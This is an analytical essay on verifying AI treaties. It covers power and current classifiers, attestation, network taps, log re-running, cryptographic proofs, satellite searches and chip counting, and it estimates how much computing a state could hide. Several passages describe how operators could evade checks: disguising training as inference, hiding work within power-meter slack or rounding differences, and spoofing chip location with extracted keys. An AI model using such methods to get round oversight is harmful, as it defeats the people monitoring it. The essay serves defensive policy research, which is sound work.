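| No biological weapons | A limited number of states in the 1970s | An accidental outbreak, people inside the programme | American intelligence suspected it, and a defector described it | Four years to the outbreak, 14 to the defection |
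| No production of CFC-11 | Many chemical plants | The gas itself, worldwide | Atmospheric scientists, then campaigners | About five years |
| No births from edited embryos | Many laboratories working with a fertility clinic | Colleagues' knowledge, a register entry | A journalist | More than a year from recruitment, and after the births |
| No mirror organisms (a call by scientists) | None yet | Specialised research and materials | No known breach | None |

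Routine inspection of declared sites uncovered none of the proven breaches in the table. North Korea is the best example of inspectors detecting a breach themselves, using laboratory samples that revealed more than the government had expected. In the other cases, the evidence came from insiders, accidents, or measurements that scientists were making anyway.

The time it takes to notice a violation depends more on what the violation emits than on how many actors could commit it. Far more organisations could have made CFC-11 than could have run a biological weapons programme on the Soviet scale, yet the gas made its producers detectable much sooner. A larger number of capable actors does make it more likely that someone will break a rule. Covert use of an AI model resembles embryo editing, because both can look like permitted work in the same building and the result may be irreversible by the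 time an outsider sees it. A large training run is more like uranium enrichment, since it takes a big installation and a long time.

### Does the nuclear analogy hold for AI?

Many proposals for controlling AI, including the MIRI draft with its declared sites and inspectors, borrow from nuclear treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop large training runs through controls on chips. It cites the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as evidence that law, verification and international institutions can together govern a dangerous technology.

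*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and collects the objections to them. Critics say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also say that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in the early nuclear age, and that AI is changing faster than institutions can respond.

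The objection about monitoring is the most serious for restrictions on use. Drawing on an earlier study by Mauricio Baker, Hatz replies that verification may be manageable if it focuses on chips, much as nuclear inspectors focus on uranium and plutonium. This approach works reasonably well for training. But chips give off no radiation, and controlling production is less useful for models than for bombs because finished models can be copied.

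Critics also point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger, though Hiroshima did not produce agreement on control either. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. War on the Rocks similarly argues that some nuclear agreements rested on an acceptance of parity, which a race for a lasting AI monopoly would not offer.

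*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) goes further and argues that every condition that helped states control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is less favorable for AI. Among other things, it describes verification of AI as impossible and the barriers to entry as low. The paper is a preliminary draft by a single author, and its conclusion applies better to secret use of a model than to the largest training runs. The control of biological weapons is also a doubtful success, since the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them after joining the Biological Weapons Convention.

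Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on more modest grounds, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings that can be useful even where the technologies differ. Toby Ord, for example, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that an AI project could not rely on secrecy to stay far ahead of its rivals. The nuclear record is worth studying for these reasons, but the biological record is probably the closer guide to covert deployment, because the equipment was ordinary, the purpose was hidden, and the decisive evidence came from a person.

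### The breaches nobody found

All these comparisons are biased because they leave out violations that nobody has discovered. The typical delay before discovery is therefore longer than the known cases suggest. South Africa shows how much a state can hide. It built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993, although other governments had long suspected a programme. The case doesn't count as a violation, because South Africa had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built the bombs.

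Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing. Suppose defectors expose six secret programmes and satellites expose four, with two programmes on both lists. The satellites found a third of the programmes that the defectors had revealed. If the two sources are independent, the satellites probably found about a third of all programmes, so the total is

6 × 4 ÷ 2 = 12.

Eight programmes are known, so the estimate implies that four remain undiscovered. But the estimate is too low if the best-hidden programmes are hard to find through either source, and a careful violator would try to hide from both.

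CFC-11 differs from the other cases because the atmosphere collects the gas from every source. Scientists could therefore calculate how much of the increase they had not traced to eastern China. No similar total exists for secret laboratories or edited embryos. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a full count of the world's chips, which could show that some were missing but not what they were running.

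## Can inspectors tell what a declared data centre is running?

Baker and colleagues divide the problem of checking computer use into three parts. Inspectors must establish that what an operator declares is true and complies with the rules, that declared data centres do nothing else, and that there are no large hidden sites. The third part requires tracking chips and searching for buildings.

Suppose Halden, the imaginary AI company, declares that one of its data centres used a certain model to answer customers. Inspectors would need evidence that this model produced the recorded answers and that it had passed the tests the agreement requires. The same approach works for many rules, because once inspectors know which models, data and code an operator used, they can test them.

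Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Any one of them, if complete, could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to get past all six.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
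| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate the total computing done | Inspectors probably also need trusted computers to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

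The last three layers depend on people and need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their scheme also covers only large-scale computing, so it could miss a few running copies of a dangerous model even if every layer worked.

### Measuring power and current

Workload classification relies on differences in how training and inference use a chip. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference. The update mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

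In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 other workloads. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

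Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They trained the classifier on three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, but the hardest 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. However, they wrote that rule for a disguise they already knew, and a dishonest operator would look for a new one.

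Chips also report their own power use, temperature and other readings. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari in which a classifier using such readings averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across 20 kinds of disguise, but 42.6 per cent on the hardest. The more serious problem is that the operator's software supplies the readings and could falsify them. An outside probe avoids this problem, but inspectors need physical access to install it.

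Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes software that learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

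That is a good result for one chip running one small model. But if 100,000 chips each raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. One false alarm is too little data to estimate the rate confidently, but a large site would clearly need a much lower rate. Even a correct alarm shows only that the work doesn't match the declaration. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

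The method also depends on the recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave out a permitted task, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever that task runs, so they can correct the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the software may learn to accept training and raise no alarm later. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the alarm with work that should set it off.

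A meter on the power supply to a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm even when its speed changes. The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

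A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. A stricter test over a whole day cut the rate to 0.1 per cent and still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective of eight disguises. In small experiments, training a model equally well with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computation. However, all the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

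These results are encouraging for limits on training. They help much less with a ban on certain uses, because permitted and forbidden uses of the same model draw about the same amount of power.

### Chips that identify their software

Attestation can identify the exact model a chip has loaded. When a program starts, the chip computes a short code, called a hash, from the software and weights. Any change to those files changes the hash. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and an inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved models.

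Some AI chips already have features of this kind. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, these features require inspectors to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. They also offer limited protection against hardware tampering and are not yet practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study of verification methods adds that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's key and use it to send false reports.

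Attestation is more useful to a national regulator than to a rival state. A company that tampered with its chips would risk prosecution, and its employees might report it. A government that broke a treaty would control both the data centre and the police. It might also have designed the chips, and then its rivals could not trust their attestation keys.

### Monitoring and slowing the network

Inspectors could also monitor the cables between chips. In MIRI's system for sampling network traffic, the operator commits to a record of what the chips did, and a separate facility checks it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping every connection into and out of a group of chips. A gateway on these connections would block signals hidden in the timing of messages or their address information. This is meant to stop operators from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out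 of the building.

Another option is to make the connections between racks of chips too slow for training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes replacing the fast cables or installing taps that verify a speed limit. The table shows how long sending a terabyte would take, which is the size of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight.

| Speed | Time to send one terabyte |
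|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second, as between racks today | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |

Ordinary training across many racks repeatedly exchanges updates of roughly this size. Text needs much less capacity. According to the same proposal, Google processed 480 trillion fragments of text a month with roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, and a rack holds about 100. Each rack therefore processed about 6,000 fragments a second, or 25 kilobytes at four bytes per fragment. Racks used only for inference would handle more, but a limit of 100 kilobytes a second leaves some room for this.

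Compression and new training methods could weaken such a limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around it, unless AI greatly sped up their research. The limit would rule out most services that send or receive video, but not a forbidden model that works in text. For example, a model looking for flaws in encryption would need to send out only a few pages when it found one.

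### Re-running a sample of the work

A log can show what a model did, but only if the log is accurate. Inspectors can test its accuracy by repeating some of the logged work.

1. The operator records each job's model, software, input and output.
2. It gives inspectors hashes of the records, so that it cannot change them later without being caught.
3. Inspectors choose some of the entries at random.
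4. A computer they trust runs those jobs again and compares the outputs with the log.

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the entries are false and that re-running an entry always shows whether it is. If inspectors check 3,000 entries, the chance that they find at least one false entry is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The result is the same for a log of a million entries as for one of a billion, so checking a very large data centre need not take much more work than checking a small one. But the method works best against frequent cheating, a limitation that matters when a few forbidden requests are enough to do lasting harm. If only 100 entries in a billion are false, 3,000 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding one. Inspectors would need about 30 million checks for a 95 per cent chance.

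Repeating a job exactly is also hard. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly and eventually lead a model to choose a different word. A prototype described at the AViD workshop overcomes this problem. Without a solution, inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a dishonest operator might hide something in them.

Even a perfect re-run only confirms that a log entry is true. If Halden honestly logs a request to find a flaw in a bank's software, the re-run will reproduce the answer, but inspectors still have to decide whether the bank asked for the test or Halden was preparing an attack. They may not have permission to read the request.

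### Work that never entered the log

Sampling the logged jobs can't reveal jobs the operator never logged. If Halden runs a forbidden model on 500 chips and leaves those jobs out, every entry in its log could still be true. To catch this, inspectors have to account for all the chip time. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the logged jobs took 216,000 and idle chips account for another 12,000, the remaining 12,000 are unexplained, which is enough to run 500 chips all day. The operator could also falsely report busy chips as idle, so inspectors would need an independent measurement of idle time.

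A power meter seems suitable, because every calculation uses energy. But the energy per calculation varies with the numbers involved, their precision and the chip's settings. Suppose the declared work could honestly use between 80 and 100 kilowatt-hours. An operator who did it for 80 could spend 20 on hidden work, and the total would still look honest. If *E*ₘₐₓ and *E*ₘᵢₙ are the most and least energy that the declared work and the site's other equipment could use, and *e* is the least energy a hidden operation can take, then

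hidden operations ≤ (*E*ₘₐₓ − *E*ₘᵢₙ) / *e*.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. The 116 per cent figure is a cautious upper limit, but one schedule they constructed hid work equal to at least 41 per cent.

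When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit on hidden capacity fell to 5.9 per cent. If that held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden capacity could still equal 590 chips, enough to run 36 copies of a trillion-weight model at 16 chips each. Chip accounting this accurate could prevent a large secret training run at that site, but not a dangerous covert deployment.

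Dean and Larsen give a similar estimate, that auditing could limit the error in a company's accounts to about 6 per cent, but it concerns a different kind of error, and nobody has yet tested it on a real company. In one of their examples, idle chips make up 7 per cent of the total. These include spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in use, so auditors would need to check that they really were idle.

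Dean and Larsen would also have companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that supposedly do not improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the computing power attributed to such projects really went to capability research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, the chance would fall to 45 per cent. To detect the mislabelling, readers would still have to recognise it from the project's description.

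Some customers pay for services that keep no transcripts, so auditors could see how much computing they used but not what they asked for. Dean and Larsen suggest attaching legal liability to the published accounts, for example by including them in financial disclosures. This might lead directors to investigate their own staff, but it would not reveal computing that a company secretly rented elsewhere.

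### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof could replace some re-runs. The operator publishes a commitment to a model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each chosen answer, it then produces a file proving that those weights generated the answer. Inspectors can check the file without seeing the weights or repeating the whole computation. If the file reveals nothing beyond the claim itself, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

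These proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more computing than the inference itself. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each fragment of text.

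| Measurement | FlashProve result |
|---|---|
| Preparation | 39 minutes per model, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Speed on one H100 | 110 fragments a second |
| Computing per GPU, compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 fragments | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

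An overhead of 72 times is too high to prove every answer, but it is manageable for a random sample. Proving one request in 10,000 would add about 0.7 per cent to the compute needed for inference. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could produce 3,000 proofs of this size in just under eight hours, and they would take up about 56 gigabytes.

The prototype still needs outside review. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match. A mistake in the code could let a false claim pass even if the mathematics is sound.

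*Sable* (2026) describes a rival system whose main proof is not zero-knowledge. Its proof for a sequence of 4,096 fragments takes up about 141 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. But about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and an inspectorate that requested 3,000 a day would have that many within a week. The system is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

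Neither system proves that the operator did nothing else. Halden could give perfect proofs for an approved model in one room while running a forbidden one next door. Inspectors would still need taps or chip accounting to detect the second model.

### Should monitors verify only inference?

Plan A would at first halt training and verify only inference, then allow verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports work on the first stage but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it. She thinks verifying training is probably harder, because monitors must check that each run stays within agreed limits. But verifying training would let some of it continue.

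Inference-only verification is simpler because the set of permitted models is fixed. A monitor can keep a list of their hashes and treat any new weights as a violation. But developers could not retrain a model even to correct a dangerous fault, and the longer the halt on training lasted, the more companies and governments would want to end it. If nobody had learned to verify permitted training by then, the only options might be to continue the halt or remove the limits altogether.

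The boundary between training and inference is also not always clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer trains it on the results. The attempts are inference, and Dean and Larsen count them that way. A declared site that ran only approved models could therefore produce training data for a hidden site. Inspectors could make this harder by checking that all outgoing data match declared answers, but a company's legitimate answers could also be useful for training.

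Restrictions on deployment have to start with verifying inference, because a non-use agreement cannot work if monitors don't know which models are running. But an agreement that verifies only inference could still allow harmful use of an approved model, and verifying training would not solve that problem either.

### Protecting secrets during inspection

Re-running a company's work on an inspector's computer could expose its weights, its methods and its customers' messages, and re-running a government's work could expose military plans. Power readings are less detailed, which the AViD report describes as an advantage for international agreements, but they may still reveal secrets, especially if the sensor is precise. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical measurements of this kind to recover details of a model's design and even its weights.

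One remedy is to do the checking in a sealed facility that has no network connection and releases only short results. If the facility could send out no more than 1,000 bits a second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years. But a page describing a valuable training method could leave in less than a minute, so inspectors would also have to control the content of the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes a design in which inspectors would work with hashes of the traffic, and neither side would need to trust a processor supplied by the other.

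Secrecy also matters when outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities, because the tests may be classified. Both sides could approve a program that runs the test inside a protected part of a chip and releases only the score. MIRI adds that the chip should confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use, because a company could otherwise submit a weaker model. This would help with an abuse like Halden's, but current chips may not be secure enough to resist an attack by a state.

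Baker and colleagues also worry that a monitoring system could give its operators too much power. They would limit monitoring to large-scale computing, let both sides examine the devices, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action the equipment can carry out.

These remedies work better for some questions than for others. A zero-knowledge proof can show which model ran without revealing its weights, but if it also hides the customer's request, inspectors cannot see what the model was used for. An approved AI system could read the requests inside the sealed facility and report only suspected violations. Both governments would have to agree on how that system should tell a security test from an attack, and neither should be able to change the system secretly.

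Errors also put confidentiality at risk, because investigating an alarm usually requires more access. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. It recommends testing the equipment to learn which faults are common, and agreeing in advance on how much more an operator must disclose after an alarm.

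### How soon could these methods be ready?

Few researchers have published estimates of when such devices could work, and those estimates are generally rough. They may also leave out the time needed to manufacture the devices, install them in hundreds of buildings and convince a rival government that they are safe.

| Method | Position by the end of 2026 | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Possible with current technology | MIRI: almost immediately, if states allow access |
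| Classification from power or current | Tests on single chips, and simulations of whole sites | No firm date |
| Classification from network traffic inside servers | Untested against a determined state | Scher and Thiergart, in 2024: less than a year, with medium feasibility |
| Attestation | Available on some chips, but weak against physical attack | No firm date for a version that could resist a state |
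| Slower links, memory wipes and checks of outgoing data | Proposals | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*: about a year |
| Sampled re-running | Prototypes | No firm date |
| Cryptographic proofs | FlashProve and *Sable* | *AViD Workshop 2026*: real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years |
| Audited computing records | A detailed proposal from November 2026 | No firm date |

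Company audits could probably start before the more secure technical methods are ready, because they use records companies can already keep. International monitoring will take longer. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that many of the methods are not ready for use at scale, although participants thought more secure systems were becoming technically feasible.

David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Inspectors and satellites would check that they stayed shut, and better verification tools would later let the data centres reopen. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies takes the same approach, and would require operators to switch off any AI chips whose use the inspectorate could not verify well enough.

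Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off much more easily than they can tell what it is running. But a shutdown would also cut off the hospitals, companies and public services that use its chips, so governments would probably accept one only if they thought the danger was immediate.

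## Can undeclared chips and data centres be found?

A government could run a forbidden system in an undeclared building even if its declared data centres were monitored perfectly. Outsiders can search for such buildings, or count the world's AI chips and look for any that are missing. Scher and Thiergart propose doing both but rely mainly on counting, because a state could probably hide a few thousand chips it already has but would struggle to make new ones in secret.

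### What satellites can see

The largest data centres, with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW), are easy to spot in commercial satellite images. They usually have a broad, flat-roofed hall, a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment with visible fans. A similar hall with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst tested these signs on two known sites.

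The company Khazna was building a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. It announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before showed disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures".

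The other site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. The analyst compared a new substation with one of known capacity and inferred that the new one could supply about 150 MW, which broadly matched the local utility's announcement. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although the company had permission for only 15. A satellite image from October showed 12.

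Images are less informative about computing power. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at Colossus to estimate the site's total power at 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. At 1.3 kW per H100, that is roughly 150,000 to 380,000 chips, so the method could easily miss an extra 100,000. Images taken during construction sometimes show where the racks will stand, but once the roof is on, nobody can see which chips are inside or what they are doing.

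In both cases the analyst already had the address. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that imagery alone could pick out even a very large data centre in an unknown location, because the buildings can look ordinary. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's map of American data centres also draws on building permits and local legal documents. A government hiding a site would not publish those. Public records are incomplete even when owners have little reason to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's existing capacity. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and secret sources, but outsiders can't tell how much better they would do.

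### Heat, power and equipment orders

Heat could show whether a building is in use. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation expects such images to show useful details of data centres, but leaves testing this to future research. Other industrial buildings also give off heat, so a hot roof alone would be weak evidence of a data centre.

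Builders of a new site also need electricity, transformers, generators and chillers. The utility will know about the electricity, and foreign suppliers may become suspicious about the equipment orders. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, which gives other governments some time to notice one before it starts running. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism* proposes combining electricity data, job advertisements, water records and satellite images, much as banks combine records to detect money laundering, but describes the idea as "very raw". Most of the suggested sources are American public records, and a secretive state may have no equivalent that outsiders can read.

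All these signals weaken as a site gets smaller. The last column below is a rough judgement based on the power each arrangement would need.

| Arrangement | Power | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s in one place | 130 MW | Large halls, substations, cooling equipment and a long period of construction |
| 100,000 H100s at 20 sites | 6.5 MW per site | Twenty ordinary-looking buildings, and perhaps the data links between them |
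| 40 H100s, enough to run the largest open-weight model of 2026 | About 50 kilowatts | Almost nothing |

A small cluster may not need any new construction. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity of more than 10 MW. Each could power 5,000 H100s if its owner removed enough other equipment. A state could also use a naval reactor, which typically produces tens of megawatts or more and doesn't appear in any utility's records. The computing that chips can do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. On that trend, work that takes 6.5 MW today would take about 0.6 MW in five years.

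Searching for data centres would also waste much of the inspectors' effort. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power was used for work other than AI. Some of these data centres run classified government networks, and their owners would strongly resist a visit even if there were no AI chips inside.

### Counting the chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the world's advanced AI chips. To set up a count, owners first declare the chips they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records and visit the sites. Cameras then show whether any chips leave, while other inspectors record new chips at the factories. At any later date,

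missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed under observation − chips located.

Suppose the factories have made the equivalent of 20 million H100s, roughly the number sold by the end of 2025. If inspectors have watched owners destroy one million and have located 18.8 million, then 200,000 are unaccounted for. That is only 1 per cent of the total, but enough to run 5,000 copies of a model that needs 40 chips per copy. Clerical errors may explain some of the gap, but inspectors cannot tell how much from the count alone.

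Every country with an advanced chip factory would have to take part, because a country that stayed out could make extra chips and report only the official output. Chips are also harder to count when they have many owners. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest tax incentives or other support for universities and small companies that move their chips into large shared data centres. They advise against putting AI chips in sensitive military facilities, where a government would be least willing to admit inspectors.

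**Location checks** could reduce the number of visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has come from at most about

200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

A chip can delay its reply to a server and seem farther away than it is, but it cannot reply faster than the signal travels. Several servers can therefore confirm that a chip is in the right region without learning which building it is in. But someone who extracts the chip's key can put it in another device near the servers while the chip itself works elsewhere. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or stolen. Many existing chips also lack the necessary features, so inspectors would have to find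 them by other means or fit a second processor beside them.

Current American law mainly regulates where companies may sell or send advanced chips. The United States restricted exports to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Registering every chip and tracking it throughout its life would go much further. A 2023 executive order required owners of very large American computing clusters to report their locations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended using location verification to keep chips from unauthorised users. Many buyers could still move a chip after the sale without any automatic check detecting it.

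### What smuggled chips reveal about tracking

The export controls offer a limited real-world test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these chips, but most of the allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

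| Alleged case | What went missing | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, a server maker | Servers worth $2.5 billion, with about 80,000 chips, sent to a front company | An American indictment, long after officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | About 50,000 chips | Journalists found a gap between its imports and Nvidia's inventory of its sites |
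| A broker calling himself William | 2,400 chips for a $120 million order | Investigative reporting |
| Chinese resale market, April to July 2025 | Chips worth more than $1 billion | Investigative reporting on the sellers |

The Megaspeed case shows how a chip count works on a small scale. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The comparison revealed a gap that no satellite could have shown, but it didn't reveal where the other chips were. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China. A single inspection also can't show where chips will be a month later. In the broker's case, the order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation, yet Epoch still counts those chips as smuggled.

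Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes a detection rate of about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It bases the central figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total depends heavily on this rate. If investigators had correctly identified 200,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and two million at 10 per cent.

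Epoch made a second estimate from the number of Chinese sellers and the amounts they handled. Its median was about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 for the estimate from known diversions. This agreement is reassuring, but the second estimate doesn't independently confirm the first, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

A treaty's inspectors should do better than export officials have, because they would have a register and the right to visit. But they would also lose some useful evidence. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers advertise, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 such dealers in 2024. A government secretly collecting chips for itself wouldn't need to advertise. Epoch points out that journalists find it harder to learn about schemes the end user runs entirely in-house.

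### How much could a government hide?

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, gives the most detailed public estimates for a large covert project. Its supplement on covert projects gives an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could hide without leaving unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. These figures are the team's judgements, and the supplement says that team members disagreed and remain very uncertain.

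In the plan's story, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. Where an estimate is only a share or only a number, the table uses that total to calculate the other.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the supplement's range | 200,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| Hidden project in one version of the story | About 500,000 | 0.25 per cent |
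| Median, before allowing for later detection | 1.5 million | 0.75 per cent |
| High end of the supplement's range | 2.8 million | 1.4 per cent |

Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of Plan A's text, gives a slightly more cautious figure. He says the planners expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

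The delay is long because the hidden project would have so little computing power. About half of the 200 million legal chips would go to AI research, so a hidden project with 500,000 chips would have one two-hundredth as many as legal research. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, it would advance at about a fourteenth of the legal pace. The authors deliberately let the legal stock of chips grow while limiting new algorithms, because a hidden project could copy published algorithms but not the chips.

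But the hidden project is large compared with today's companies. Half a million H100s is not far below the 615,000 that SpaceXAI used in December 2025, and could run more than 30,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. So the estimates support Plan A's claim that a hidden project would probably lose a long research race, but they give little reassurance about a single attack with a finished model.

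The record of export controls also suggests that the estimates are optimistic. Smugglers had apparently moved about 3 per cent of the world's computing power into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the high end of Plan A's range. The two figures measure different things, since a smuggled chip may sit in a commercial data centre that China would be willing to declare. But the comparison shows how much tracking would have to improve, and Plan A assumes that the American government would make few mistakes.

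Critics have questioned whether computing power would limit a hidden project for long, since a more efficient algorithm could make modest hardware dangerous. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant replies that roughly 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on having large amounts of computing power to develop or use them. Elsewhere, a critic argues that if a human brain does the equivalent of a million billion operations a second, 1.5 million H100s could match more than a million brains. Nobody knows how to write software that efficient, and estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain. But the hidden project would have years to look for such software, and the prohibited lines of research would be an obvious place to start.

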